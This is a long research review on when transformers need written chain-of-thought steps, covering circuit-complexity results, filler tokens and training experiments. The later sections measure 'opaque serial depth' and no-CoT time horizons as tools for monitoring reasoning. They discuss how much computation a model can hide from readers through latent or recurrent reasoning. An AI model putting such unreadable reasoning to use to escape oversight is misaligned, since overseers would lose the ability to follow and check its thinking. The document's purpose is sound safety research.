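These results depend heavily on the simplified form of attention. With ordinary averaging, a single layer can in theory compute parity without a chain. In practice, transformers trained without a chain have difficulty computing parity on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin, who attribute this to parity's sensitivity to every bit. A model that computes parity needs very finely balanced weights, which training is unlikely to find, and a chain makes the balance much less delicate.

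Experiments with ordinary attention support the view that the number of steps needed grows roughly linearly with input length, at least for models trained by the usual methods. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for inputs of up to 500 bits and kept only every $k$-th step of the full chain. The models succeeded up to about $k = 3$. For the median, where the full chain lists the smaller half of the numbers in order, some training runs failed when every other step was left out. It is an open question whether models could learn any of these tasks with a different chain of less than linear length.

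Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, derive exact token counts for an even simpler model, with one layer and heads that each read a single position. One step of a single head amounts to going down a list of possible facts about the input, such as "position 8 contains a 3", and stopping at the first true one. The results of earlier steps determine which list is used next. The *rank* of a problem is the smallest number of such steps that always leads to the answer. Barceló and colleagues prove that the rank equals the smallest possible number of chain tokens, counting the answer itself.

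Their main example is following pointers through a table. Suppose entry 1 contains 4, entry 4 contains 2, and entry 2 contains 5. Starting at entry 1 and following three pointers gives 5, and the model can write 4, 2 and 5 in turn. Following $t$ pointers takes exactly $t$ tokens once the table is long enough, and adding more heads does not reduce the number. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* had already shown that a one-layer model with ordinary attention also needs a number of tokens proportional to $t$, at least for suitable combinations of $t$ and table size, so the difficulty does not come from the simplified attention.

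Finding the position of the $k$-th 1 in a string of bits takes the one-layer model exactly $k$ tokens, probably because of that model's limits. With a second layer and attention that averages over positions in the ordinary way, a transformer could count the 1s up to each position and then find where the count reaches $k$. More layers also shorten the chain for pointers. Each layer can follow one pointer before the model writes a token, so a model with $L$ layers needs only about $t/L$ tokens to follow $t$ pointers.

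### Filler tokens

A chain of thought gives a model both new content and more positions at which to compute. To separate the two, researchers replace the chain with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The model does not have to write the dots itself, so it can process them all in a single pass, without feeding any result back to the first layer.

Extra positions still add parallel work. Attention compares pairs of positions, so the work in a pass grows at most with the square of the number of tokens, as Svete and colleagues point out. Some problems in TC0 seem to need more work than that, and filler tokens raise the limit.

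London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use a construction similar to that of Li and colleagues. They assign a filler token to every gate and every wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies the results of earlier gates to the wires, and the next layer combines them at the gates. All the gates on one level of the circuit finish at the same time, so two transformer layers compute one level.

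In the circuit with two gates, the model has computed the NOT after two layers and the AND after four. A circuit with 100 levels would take 200 layers, however many dots the model received. With written tokens, a fixed number of layers would be enough for this circuit, but the model would need one pass for each gate.

London and Kanade prove that filler tokens cannot make up for missing layers in general. When numbers have a fixed number of bits, a transformer with any given number of layers fails on some problem that a deeper one can solve with filler, even if the shallower one gets polynomially many filler tokens. The proof doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

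They also prove that at fixed precision, filler lets transformers solve problems they could not solve without it, if each input length may have its own model. With logarithmic precision, filler lets transformers solve every problem in TC0, but nobody has proved that they can't do this without filler. A proof would probably require stronger lower bounds for threshold circuits than theorists have proved so far.

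Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, use logic to arrive at TC0. A condition such as "there are three numbers in the list that add up to zero" involves three positions, and $n^3$ filler tokens provide one for every combination of three, so the tokens can test all the combinations in parallel. In general, $n^k$ filler tokens are enough for a condition with $k$ variables.

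The same paper shows that repeating a block of layers can take a model beyond TC0 while it still processes all the tokens in parallel. If the model has filler and repeats the block a number of times proportional to $(\log n)^d$, it can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$ can solve. With $d = 1$, these include the cups problem. The repeated layers supply the depth, and the filler supplies the width. Svete and colleagues find the same pattern for fixed-precision models, but with circuits that have no majority gates.

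If $d$ can be any fixed number, a transformer with both filler and repeated layers can solve every problem that has a fast parallel solution, one whose depth grows no faster than some power of $\log n$. With written tokens, it can solve every problem in P, which most theorists believe is a larger class.

For some problems, filler may be a poor substitute for tokens with content, even when it is sufficient in principle. In the model where each head reads a single position, Amiri and colleagues prove that computing parity with a chain of dots takes a number of tokens that grows faster than any polynomial, while a chain with content needs only about $N$ tokens.

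### Training models to use filler

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models from scratch on a problem that suits filler well. Given a list of multi-digit items, the model must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits (1, 7 and 2) and their second digits (0, 3 and 7) each add up to 10, which leaves zero when the carry is dropped.

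With filler, the model can give each pair of items its own dot. The dot for 10 and 73 computes their sum, 83, in one layer. In the next layer, it finds an item, 27, that brings 83 to 00. The dots for the other five pairs go through the same steps in parallel, and the final position only has to check whether any dot found a match.

The transformer had four layers and 34 million parameters, and it reached 100% accuracy with filler. Pfau and colleagues trained the models without filler for five times as many steps, but their accuracy was still low on the harder versions. The gap widened as the lists grew to 12 items, the longest length tested.

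On another task, the model had to count the pairs that added up to zero, but every digit of the input had been shifted by an amount given only at the end. The positions holding the list could not undo the shift because they could not attend to later text. Adding dots after the list gave the model positions that could undo it, and with them it reached 94%.

The theory does not fully explain why the models without filler failed on the first task. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Sanford and colleagues that a transformer with 10 million parameters should handle lists of up to 10,000 items in one pass, but consider it unrealistic because it ignores whether training can find the right weights. Their experiment therefore shows that filler makes a solution much easier to learn, but it does not rule out that a four-layer transformer could solve the problem without filler.

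Learning to use filler was also difficult. The models that succeeded on the three-number problem were trained on a mix of examples with dots and examples with written chains, which listed the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order. No sum in such a chain depends on an earlier one, so a model can transfer the same calculations to the dots. When Pfau and colleagues instead used chains whose later steps depended on earlier results, the models did not learn to use the dots effectively.

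London and Kanade had similar trouble with parity. Their two-layer transformers, trained on strings of 20 to 300 bits, did no better than chance at any length when the correct final answer was the only training signal. They therefore added a training target at every position. The $j$-th filler token had to indicate whether the input contained at least $j$ ones. Alternately adding and subtracting these results gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

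With these targets and one filler token per input bit, the models did better than those without filler, whose accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 bits. Filler probably helps partly because every filler token can attend to the whole input, while in an ordinary language model only the last input token can. When London and Kanade let every input token attend to the whole input instead of adding filler, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, but filler did better still.

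The comparison is not entirely fair to the ordinary model without filler. Each of its positions could attend only to the bits up to that point, so its training targets were the parities of the bits so far, which form a serial chain. Amiri and colleagues also tested dots on parity and found that they helped much less than a written chain, even when they far outnumbered the input bits. Much of London and Kanade's success may therefore come from the target they gave each dot.

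Most written reasoning proceeds step by step, so ordinary training text contains few examples of the parallel reasoning that taught models to use filler dots. Even so, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports modest gains from filler in two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

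## What it means for a task to need written steps

Researchers use proofs about circuits, failed training runs and drops in benchmark scores to argue that a task needs a chain of thought. These kinds of evidence support different claims, and the word "need" covers at least four of them:

| Written steps are needed | if |
|---|---|
| in principle | no model with a fixed number of layers can answer directly at every input length |
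| in training | weights for answering directly exist, but training does not find them |
| by a model | a particular model usually fails on this kind of question when it answers directly |
| for an answer | the model would have answered this one question differently without writing |

We would have to look at individual answers to tell whether a model still needs written steps once it has its answer, but most of the evidence concerns tasks, training methods or whole sets of questions.

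### More depth or more labels

Li and colleagues tested whether tasks that need written steps in principle also need them in practice. They trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, varying the number of layers and the input length. Every model had vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads. Each model trained for up to a million training steps, with 64 newly generated examples per step, so memorising examples helped little.

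| Task | Input | Chain | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Numbers from 0 to 6 | The running total, modulo 7 | In TC0 |
| Five cups | Random rearrangements | The combined rearrangement after each move | Complete for NC1 |
| Iterated squaring | A prime $p$, a number $r$ and a row of squaring signs | The remainder after each squaring | Resembles a problem that cryptographers believe to be serial |
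| Circuit evaluation | A random circuit, gate by gate | Each gate's type, inputs and output | Complete for P |

A model trained to write a chain receives many more correct values per example than one trained only on final answers. Its advantage could therefore come from the extra information about the task instead of the extra serial steps. To separate the two, Li and colleagues compared three training conditions:

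- **Answer only.** The model has to predict the final answer, and training corrects nothing else.
- **Labels only.** The model also has to predict the intermediate results, each at a suitable position in the input. For the cups, it predicts the combined rearrangement so far as it goes through the list. It never receives these results as input.
- **Chain of thought.** The model writes the same intermediate results after the question and reads them back.

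Models in the labels-only condition receive the same intermediate results as models trained on chains. If only that information mattered, the two groups should do about equally well.

On the cups, models without a chain mostly named the right number for about 20% of the places in the final row, which is what guessing one number out of five would give. Models with a chain solved the task. Chains also gave much better results than labels alone on iterated squaring and circuit evaluation, especially in models with few layers. With a chain, a single layer was enough for iterated squaring. On modular addition, shallow models trained with labels alone did well at moderate lengths, and the chain made a large difference only on long inputs. Training with labels always gave better results than training with answers alone, but it could not replace the chain.

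Li and colleagues also graded the chain models more strictly. They counted an example as correct only if the model predicted every token of the chain, even though a model can sometimes reach the right answer through a faulty chain.

Feeding results back adds serial steps and also makes each step easier to learn, and this comparison does not separate the two effects. A chain model only has to learn how one move changes a row, while a labels-only model has to learn at the tenth move how ten moves combine. A labels-only model's failure therefore does not prove that no setting of its weights could solve the task.

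In iterated squaring, for example, the task is to square $r$ again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. Cryptographers believe that for certain large values of $p$, no parallel method is much faster than doing the squarings one at a time. Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000, which they acknowledge do not meet the conditions of that conjecture. Such small primes allow a shortcut, because every sequence of remainders starts to repeat within $p$ steps. For $p = 7$ and $r = 3$, the remainders are 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on, so after a million squarings the answer is 4. Although this version of the task needs written steps in training, a fixed-depth circuit could in principle do it without them, by counting the squaring signs and looking up the answer in a table with fewer than 170 million entries.

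A later experiment with the cups provides better evidence that depth is the obstacle. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on lists of up to 128 moves, with labels at every position. Each move was one of the 60 *even* rearrangements of five cups, those that an even number of swaps can produce. This group, called $A_5$, is as hard for circuits as the full set of 120. Without a chain, two-layer models kept track of about the first 8 moves, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Labels were equally plentiful for all three, so the differences probably come from depth.

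The trained eight-layer models thus handled lists longer than 64 moves, the length that the known construction guarantees for 32 layers. Each move was a single token and the models had nothing else to learn, so a language model may need more layers for the same list.

### Solutions that training does not find

Parity and multiplication are both in TC0, but trained transformers have trouble with them when they answer directly. Amiri and colleagues relate this to *average sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For a yes-or-no function $f$ of $N$ bits, it is

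$$\mathrm{as}_N(f) = \frac{1}{2^N} \sum_{x} \bigl|\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}\bigr|,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For parity, every bit always matters, so the average sensitivity is $N$.

For addition, by contrast, each digit of the sum has an average sensitivity below 4, however long the numbers are. Flipping a bit $k$ places to the right of a digit changes that digit only if it changes a carry and the carry passes through every place in between. For random numbers, this has probability $2^{-k}$, and these probabilities add up to less than 4 across both numbers. For multiplication, Amiri and colleagues find that sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input. This fits the observation that transformers learn to add much more easily than to multiply, although both tasks are in TC0.

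The model faces a different obstacle when it must first learn which bits affect the answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. Computing the parity is easy once the subset is known, but the model has to find the subset from examples. If 32 of 64 input bits are in the subset, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possibilities.

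Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. This works badly here because a nearly correct guess earns no credit. A model that has found 31 of the 32 bits and computes their parity is still right on exactly half of all inputs. Any two different subsets give answers that agree on half the inputs, and as a result the gradient hardly depends on which subset is the right one. If $P$ is the set of possible subsets and $F$ bounds the size of the model's own gradients, then the variance of the error's gradient across subsets is at most

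$$\frac{F^2}{|P|}.$$

In the 64-bit example, the gradient typically varies by less than a billionth of $F$, so a small amount of noise can hide the difference.

Kim and Suzuki prove that any method that relies on such noisy gradients needs many steps. Their lower bound is exponential only if the number of training examples is too, and it assumes the noise is chosen in the least helpful way. The result also does not cover methods that compare examples directly, such as Gaussian elimination (the standard way to solve systems of linear equations), which finds the subset quickly.

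Intermediate labels make the problem much easier. Kim and Suzuki arrange the 32 bits in a tree, where each node is the parity of the two nodes below it. At the lowest level, the model has to find which two of the 64 bits give a particular label, out of only 2,016 possible pairs. The right pair matches the label on every example, while a wrong pair matches about half the time, so the gradient points to the right one. With *teacher forcing*, which also gives the model the correct earlier results as input during training, a one-layer transformer can learn the whole tree in a single update.

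Their experiments compare several ways of training on 100,000 examples of 64 bits each. One model could feed its own output back 31 times but was trained only on the final answer. It did no better than guessing, even though it had enough serial steps. This setup reverses the labels-only condition of Li and colleagues, in which models had labels for the intermediate steps but could not feed their output back.

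Labels and feedback were not always enough either. A model that received labels for the intermediate results but worked from its own earlier outputs reduced its error on some of these results, but it never predicted the final parity better than chance because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. Teacher forcing solved this, as did a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced useful results.

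*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general measure of what makes a task hard to learn. The *globality degree* is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs in the input, carry usable information about the answer. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than some inverse power of the input length. For the parity of $k$ known positions out of $n$, with $k$ at most $n/2$, the degree is $k$, because any $k-1$ of the relevant bits carry no usable information.

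They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if this degree stays fixed as the input grows, a limit they call the *globality barrier*. This barrier does not explain why transformers have trouble with the parity of a whole string, because the number of ones already determines that answer. Average sensitivity offers an explanation for that difficulty.

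Their main test is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a graph with $2n$ points, which form either one loop or two separate loops of equal size. The model has to say whether two given points are connected. Any $n-1$ links look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least $n$. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for $n = 7$ or more within 100,000 training steps. The model probably had enough layers, because it could follow seven links in three rounds if each round doubled the distance covered. For larger models, with up to 85 million parameters, the number of training steps needed also grew rapidly with $n$.

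Abbe and colleagues prove the barrier for a variant with either one loop or three, assuming that training starts from random weights and that attention runs in both directions. They extend the proof to models that can write intermediate tokens but receive no guidance on what to write. In their experiments, useful intermediate labels remove the barrier. Transformers learned to write the running parity after each bit, where each step has degree 2, and to trace a loop point by point, where each step has degree 3. Large language models start from different conditions, since they have already seen a lot of step-by-step text before being trained to reason.

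Experiments by He and colleagues include an especially clear case of a task that models need written steps to learn. The task combines even rearrangements of four cups with a counter that runs from 0 to 4. It has 60 possible states, as many as the even rearrangements of five cups, but a fixed-depth circuit can solve it at any length. Models trained with a chain solved it at every length tested. Without a chain, models answered one in four correctly on lists of 128 moves. Counting the moves of each kind determines the counter and narrows the cups to four arrangements, so the models had apparently learned to count and then guessed among the four.

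The way a model is trained can also make it need a longer chain than its depth requires. He et al. trained models on $A_5$ to write only every $k$-th row. Only models that wrote every row succeeded, which they take as evidence that the chain must grow with the input. But a chain with half the rows also grows with the input, and four-layer models had tracked about 30 moves in one pass, so they had enough depth to apply two moves per written row. The shortened chains probably failed because they left out the labels for the skipped moves, while the direct models had received a label for every move.

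### Typical lists and worst lists

A task needs written steps in principle even if direct answering fails on only a tiny share of inputs. Finding out how much accuracy is possible without a chain therefore requires looking at typical inputs as well. The *ceiling* of a task, as He and colleagues define it, is the best accuracy that fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on a given distribution of long inputs.

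For the cups, typical lists are about as hard as the hardest ones, because random rearrangements that cancel out can disguise any list as a random one. This method is called a *random self-reduction*. Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the moves in order, and let $y = g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n$ be their combined effect. Draw random rearrangements $h_0, \dots, h_n$ and replace each move with

$$\tilde g_i = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i.$$

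The masked list then has the combined effect

$$\tilde y = h_0^{-1}\, y\, h_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = h_0\, \tilde y\, h_n^{-1}.$$

The masked list is uniformly random whatever the original was, even if no move in the original changed anything.

If a fixed-depth solver is right on 90% of random lists, a majority vote over 21 masked versions of any list is wrong about once in a million times. There are $120^n$ lists of $n$ moves, and voting over a number of masked versions proportional to $n$ brings the probability of error below $1/120^n$. Some fixed choice of masks must then work for every list of that length, and that choice can be built into a circuit.

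A direct solver with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot stay at 90% accuracy on random lists as they get longer, unless TC0 equals NC1.

Majority voting does not work for a weak solver, because a wrong answer might be more common than the right one. He and colleagues solve this problem for $A_5$ by masking, which makes the solver's errors follow the same pattern on every list. The circuit can then store that pattern in advance, run the solver many times, and pick the answer that best fits the observed guesses. This works for any solver whose accuracy exceeds 1 in 60 by a margin that shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the list length.

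He and colleagues trace the masking step and the underlying hardness result to a 2013 paper by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) uses similar masking in $A_5$ for a problem about inferring a tree's root label from its leaf labels.

The possible accuracy depends heavily on which moves appear in the lists:

| Moves | Accuracy of blind guessing | Ceiling on long lists |
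|---|---|---|
| Steps of a counter from 0 to 59 | 1 in 60 | 100% |
| Even rearrangements of four cups, with a counter from 0 to 4 | 1 in 60 | 100% |
| All rearrangements of five cups | 1 in 120 | 1 in 60 |
| Even rearrangements of five cups | 1 in 60 | 1 in 60 |
| Even rearrangements of five cups, almost always with at most three that move a cup | 1 in 60 | Close to 100% |

The first four rows are for uniformly random lists. The limits for five cups assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. When all 120 rearrangements are allowed as moves, a circuit can count the odd moves and rule out half of the possible final arrangements, which doubles its chance of guessing correctly.

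In the last row, the circuit only has to find the few moves that do anything and look up their combined effect. The task still needs written steps in principle, because some rare lists remain hard, but a model without a chain could answer nearly every question. Masking would not rule this out, because it turns this distribution's typical lists into lists that almost never occur in it.

Many ordinary distributions may contain such easy cases. Abbe and colleagues also trained a transformer on random graphs with 24 points and 24 links, where connected points were one to four links apart. It reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Further tests suggested that it relied on clues such as how many links each point had, which the cycle task removes.

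The same issue arises with random circuits. If each gate takes its two inputs at random from all earlier gates, the longest path through a thousand gates is usually a few dozen steps long. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, but an experiment on circuits like these gives little evidence about the hardest ones.

### From a model's scores to a single answer

A particular model may need written steps for questions that pose no difficulty in principle. He and colleagues gave the $A_5$ task in words to Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object and listed what each rotation did to each orientation. The model had to work out the final orientation after 4 to 16 rotations.

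With its full chain, the largest model was right on 62% of lists with four rotations and 29% of lists with eight. Without a chain, or with filler of the same length in its place, no model scored above 3% on lists of any length, where guessing would give 1.7%. Four rotations take only two rounds of merging, so the theory of circuits does not explain this failure. The models also scored no higher than 3% without a chain when the rotations behaved like a simple counter, a task that small transformers had learned to do directly. The Qwen3 models needed written steps because of what they had learned, or failed to learn, about using a long table in a prompt.

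Scores like these put limits on how many individual answers depended on the chain. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model gets right with its chain, and $b$ the share it gets right without one. The questions it gets right only with the chain make up at least

$$a - b$$

of the total. The share is larger if there are also questions that the model gets right only without the chain. It cannot exceed $1 - b$, because the model must get those questions wrong when it answers directly. For the largest Qwen3 model and four rotations, at least 59% of the answers were right only because of the chain.

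The small models trained on $A_5$ were right on every list with a chain, but on only about one in 60, the rate expected by chance, after He et al. replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template. Nearly every correct answer therefore depended on the chain. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, accuracy was 71% to 80% with the chain and again at chance without it.

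The limits are wider on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest, Qwen3-32B, still solved a third of the problems with an empty chain. The model clearly needs its written reasoning for the benchmark as a whole, but for up to a third of the problems the right answer does not depend on it, and the average alone does not identify which ones.

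These figures may also overstate the need for written steps, because a model trained to write long chains may be bad at answering directly, and training it to do so might raise its score. The theorems of He and colleagues do not settle by how much, since they concern inputs of growing length, whereas a large enough table could contain all the answers to a fixed set of 500 problems.

A proof that a task needs written steps also doesn't show that a particular answer depended on them. Suppose the question is whether cup A ends up in position 1 after 600 random moves. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed stack of layers cannot answer this reliably for ever longer lists of moves. But cup A ends up elsewhere on 80% of lists, so a model that always answers "no" is right on all of those. If a model would answer "no" without writing any steps, its chain makes no difference to the answer on those lists,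 even if it tracks every move correctly.

Even when a model needs written steps to learn a task, it may not need them to answer every input correctly. For example, a model that has failed to learn which bits determine the parity still gives the correct parity for half of all inputs. On those inputs, a chain that computes the parity step by step leads to the answer the model would have given anyway.

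Erasing the chain and asking again therefore shows whether the chain changed the answer, but not whether the model knew the answer or was lucky. Repeating the same question may not help, because a model that always says "no" gives the same answer each time. A better check is to change a move so that cup A does end up in position 1, and see whether the direct answer changes to "yes". If it stays at "no", the model could not solve the problem without writing, even though it answered the original question correctly.

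## How much large models do without writing it down

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real model has a fixed number of layers and gets questions of limited length. Researchers have used two methods to study how much such a model can do before it writes anything. They count the sequential operations an architecture allows in one pass, which gives an upper bound, and they stop models from writing any steps and record which questions the models still get right.

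### Opaque serial depth

Layers are an awkward unit for such a count, because designs differ in what they put into a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count basic operations instead. They treat the model as a circuit whose wires carry numbers of a fixed precision. A gate may combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. It may also apply a piecewise smooth function to a single number, such as the step that sets negative numbers to zero. For a network with weights $\theta$ and $S$ parameters that computes the function $f_\theta$, they define

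$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

Here $C$ ranges over all circuits that compute $f_\theta$ with a number of gates polynomial in $S$, and $P$ over the paths through $C$ from an input to an output. The depth is the length of the longest path in the shallowest such circuit. The limit on size rules out very large lookup tables, whose depth grows only with the number of inputs. This limit makes little difference for current transformers, which typically have far more inputs than sequential operations, but without it a future network whose depth far exceeded its number of inputs could look shallow.

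The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read. For each readable point $u$, let $f_\theta^u$ be the function that computes $u$ from the readable points before it, with no other readable point in between. The *opaque serial depth* is then

$$\max_u \; \mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta^u).$$

In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the opaque depth is the depth of a single forward pass at the maximum text length. A long chain of thought increases the total depth of the computation but not its opaque depth.

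Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes two rounds. Each neuron in the second multiplies four values by weights in one round, adds up the products in two, and removes negative results in one. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition. The bound is

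$$(1+1) + (1+2+1) + (1+2) = 9.$$

They apply the same method to Gemma 3, Google's family of openly available language models. In the smallest version, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each takes 169 rounds. The other four attend to the whole text and take $151 + 2\log_2 T$ rounds each for a text of $T$ tokens. The $2\log_2 T$ term is there because attention adds up numbers from all positions twice. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into probabilities at the end takes another 48 rounds.

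| Model | Layers | Upper bound for $T$ tokens | At the longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Text length hardly matters. Doubling the text adds eight rounds to the thousands that the smallest model already has.

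Other designs behave very differently. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the length of the internal vectors, and $T_{\mathrm{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps between question and answer:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most as |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | $L \, T_{\mathrm{cot}} (\log T + \log D)$ |

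In a recurrent network, an opaque path can move forward through all the tokens as well as up through the layers. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its last vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so each step adds the depth of a whole pass to the opaque path if people cannot read the vectors. A model the size of Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 latent steps could have opaque paths about 4.5 million operations long. If a model can also store unreadable vectors and retrieve them for later questions, $L$, $T$ and $D$ no longer limit the depth.

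### A ceiling on depth is not a measure of skill

The bound of 4,490 counts operations, not reasoning steps. Most of these operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, and a single useful step, such as finding the latest row of cups, takes at least one whole layer. The bound also depends only on the architecture, so a model with random weights has the same bound as a trained one.

Extra depth also helps some tasks more than others. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for tracking cups guarantees 32 moves with the 26 layers of the smallest Gemma model and 16,384 moves with the 62 layers of the largest. The guaranteed number of moves grows by a factor of 512 between the two models, while the operation count grows by a factor of 2.6. For a chain of lookups that can't be merged, the same extra layers would allow at most about 2.4 times as many steps.

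Conventions for counting serial operations also differ. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites an estimate by Fabien Roger of about 400 serial operations for one pass of GPT-3, a far larger model than Gemma 3 1B. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who had asked specialists in circuit complexity how useful a limit on depth is. He says they agreed that it achieves much only if the limit is very low.

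Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since proposed a more specific version of the measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable. They suggest testing whether people can use a point's content to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering whether training pushed that content towards human language. Redwood turns the second idea into rules that developers can apply before training. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text, code or other material that people understand. Under these rules, developers must not add new symbols that lack such an origin, alter the model so that tokens stand for another kind of data, or train it by passing gradients back through the tokens. A chain of thought that later becomes garbled still counts as readable, so a low score does not guarantee that anyone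 can follow the reasoning.

Redwood also allows more powerful gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to $10^{26}$ of them. One gate can now multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and set a negative total to zero. Sums also take fewer rounds, since two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value. The bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. The little network's depth falls from 9 to 1, because one gate can compute any function of its single input. Because these figures depend on the gates allowed, they are useful mainly for comparing architectures under the same rules. Redwood suggests that developers with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

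Even then, the comparison can mislead. In the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers runs two small normalisation procedures of about 100 rounds each, or about 12,200 rounds in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can hardly carry out any reasoning. Redwood attributes the resulting score to a flaw in its own definition.

### How long a question can be

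A direct test is to ask the model a question and allow no written steps. Researchers often compare different kinds of question by how long people take to solve them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human solving time at which the model answers half the questions correctly.

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated this horizon for mathematics problems at about 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using a model's estimates of how long the problems take humans. A broader 2026 study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, tested 14 models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026) on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and tasks related to AI safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any chain of thought (CoT) before the answer.

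The researchers fitted a curve to the success rate at each human solving time $t$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + s \ln t)}}, \qquad t_{50} = e^{-c/s}.$$

The slope $s$ is negative, because success is rarer on questions that take humans longer. Some human times came from existing data and some from small trials. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, with examples of measured times in its prompt.

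GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. The trend was similar when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, so it does not seem to result from using a model to estimate the other times. The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend, and the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to about an hour.

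As a second measure, they had o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, attempt each question eight times, and counted the tokens in its shortest successful chain. GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions for which that chain was about 1,500 tokens long. The comparison shows that a written solution can be far longer than a stronger model needs. It does not show that GPT-5.5 carried out 1,500 dependent steps in one pass, because GPT-5.5 may know facts that o3-mini had to work out, do several parts of a problem at once, or use a shortcut that o3-mini's chain did not follow.

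Horizons have grown faster when models are allowed to reason in writing. Ward and colleagues report that the testing organisation METR found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks in which models write out reasoning and use tools. At that rate, the horizon would grow about fourfold in a year, compared with about twofold at the 373-day doubling time for direct answering. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to written reasoning, since the two trends separate after GPT-4. But the studies used different tasks, and the uncertainty interval for the direct-answering doubling time includes 182 days, so dividing one horizon by the other would not show how much the chain of thought contributes.

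Some of the measured ability also comes from memory. The benchmarks include factual questions, and a model may simply recall answers that a person may need minutes to work out. However, better prompts or training in direct answering might raise the scores.

Model depth explains only part of the growth, if any. Redwood Research estimates that depth in open models is on course to double every three to four years, far more slowly than the horizon. However, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that in experiments with open models, the horizon doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in layers. At Redwood's estimated rate, depth would grow by that factor in about 16 months, not much longer than the horizon takes to double. According to the article, several other factors differed between the models, and the exact figure is unreliable. Models with more layers usually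 have more parameters too, and the experiments could not fully separate the effects of the two.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and these benchmarks were soon too easy to measure it well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports results on 37 of them, 31 with short answers and six with longer ones. Without written reasoning, Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. When a model correctly answers nearly all the long questions in a benchmark, the results give little information about the question length at which its success rate falls to half.

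The researchers tried to correct for this by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would get every question wrong. They also tried leaving out the benchmarks that had become too easy.

| Short-answer benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
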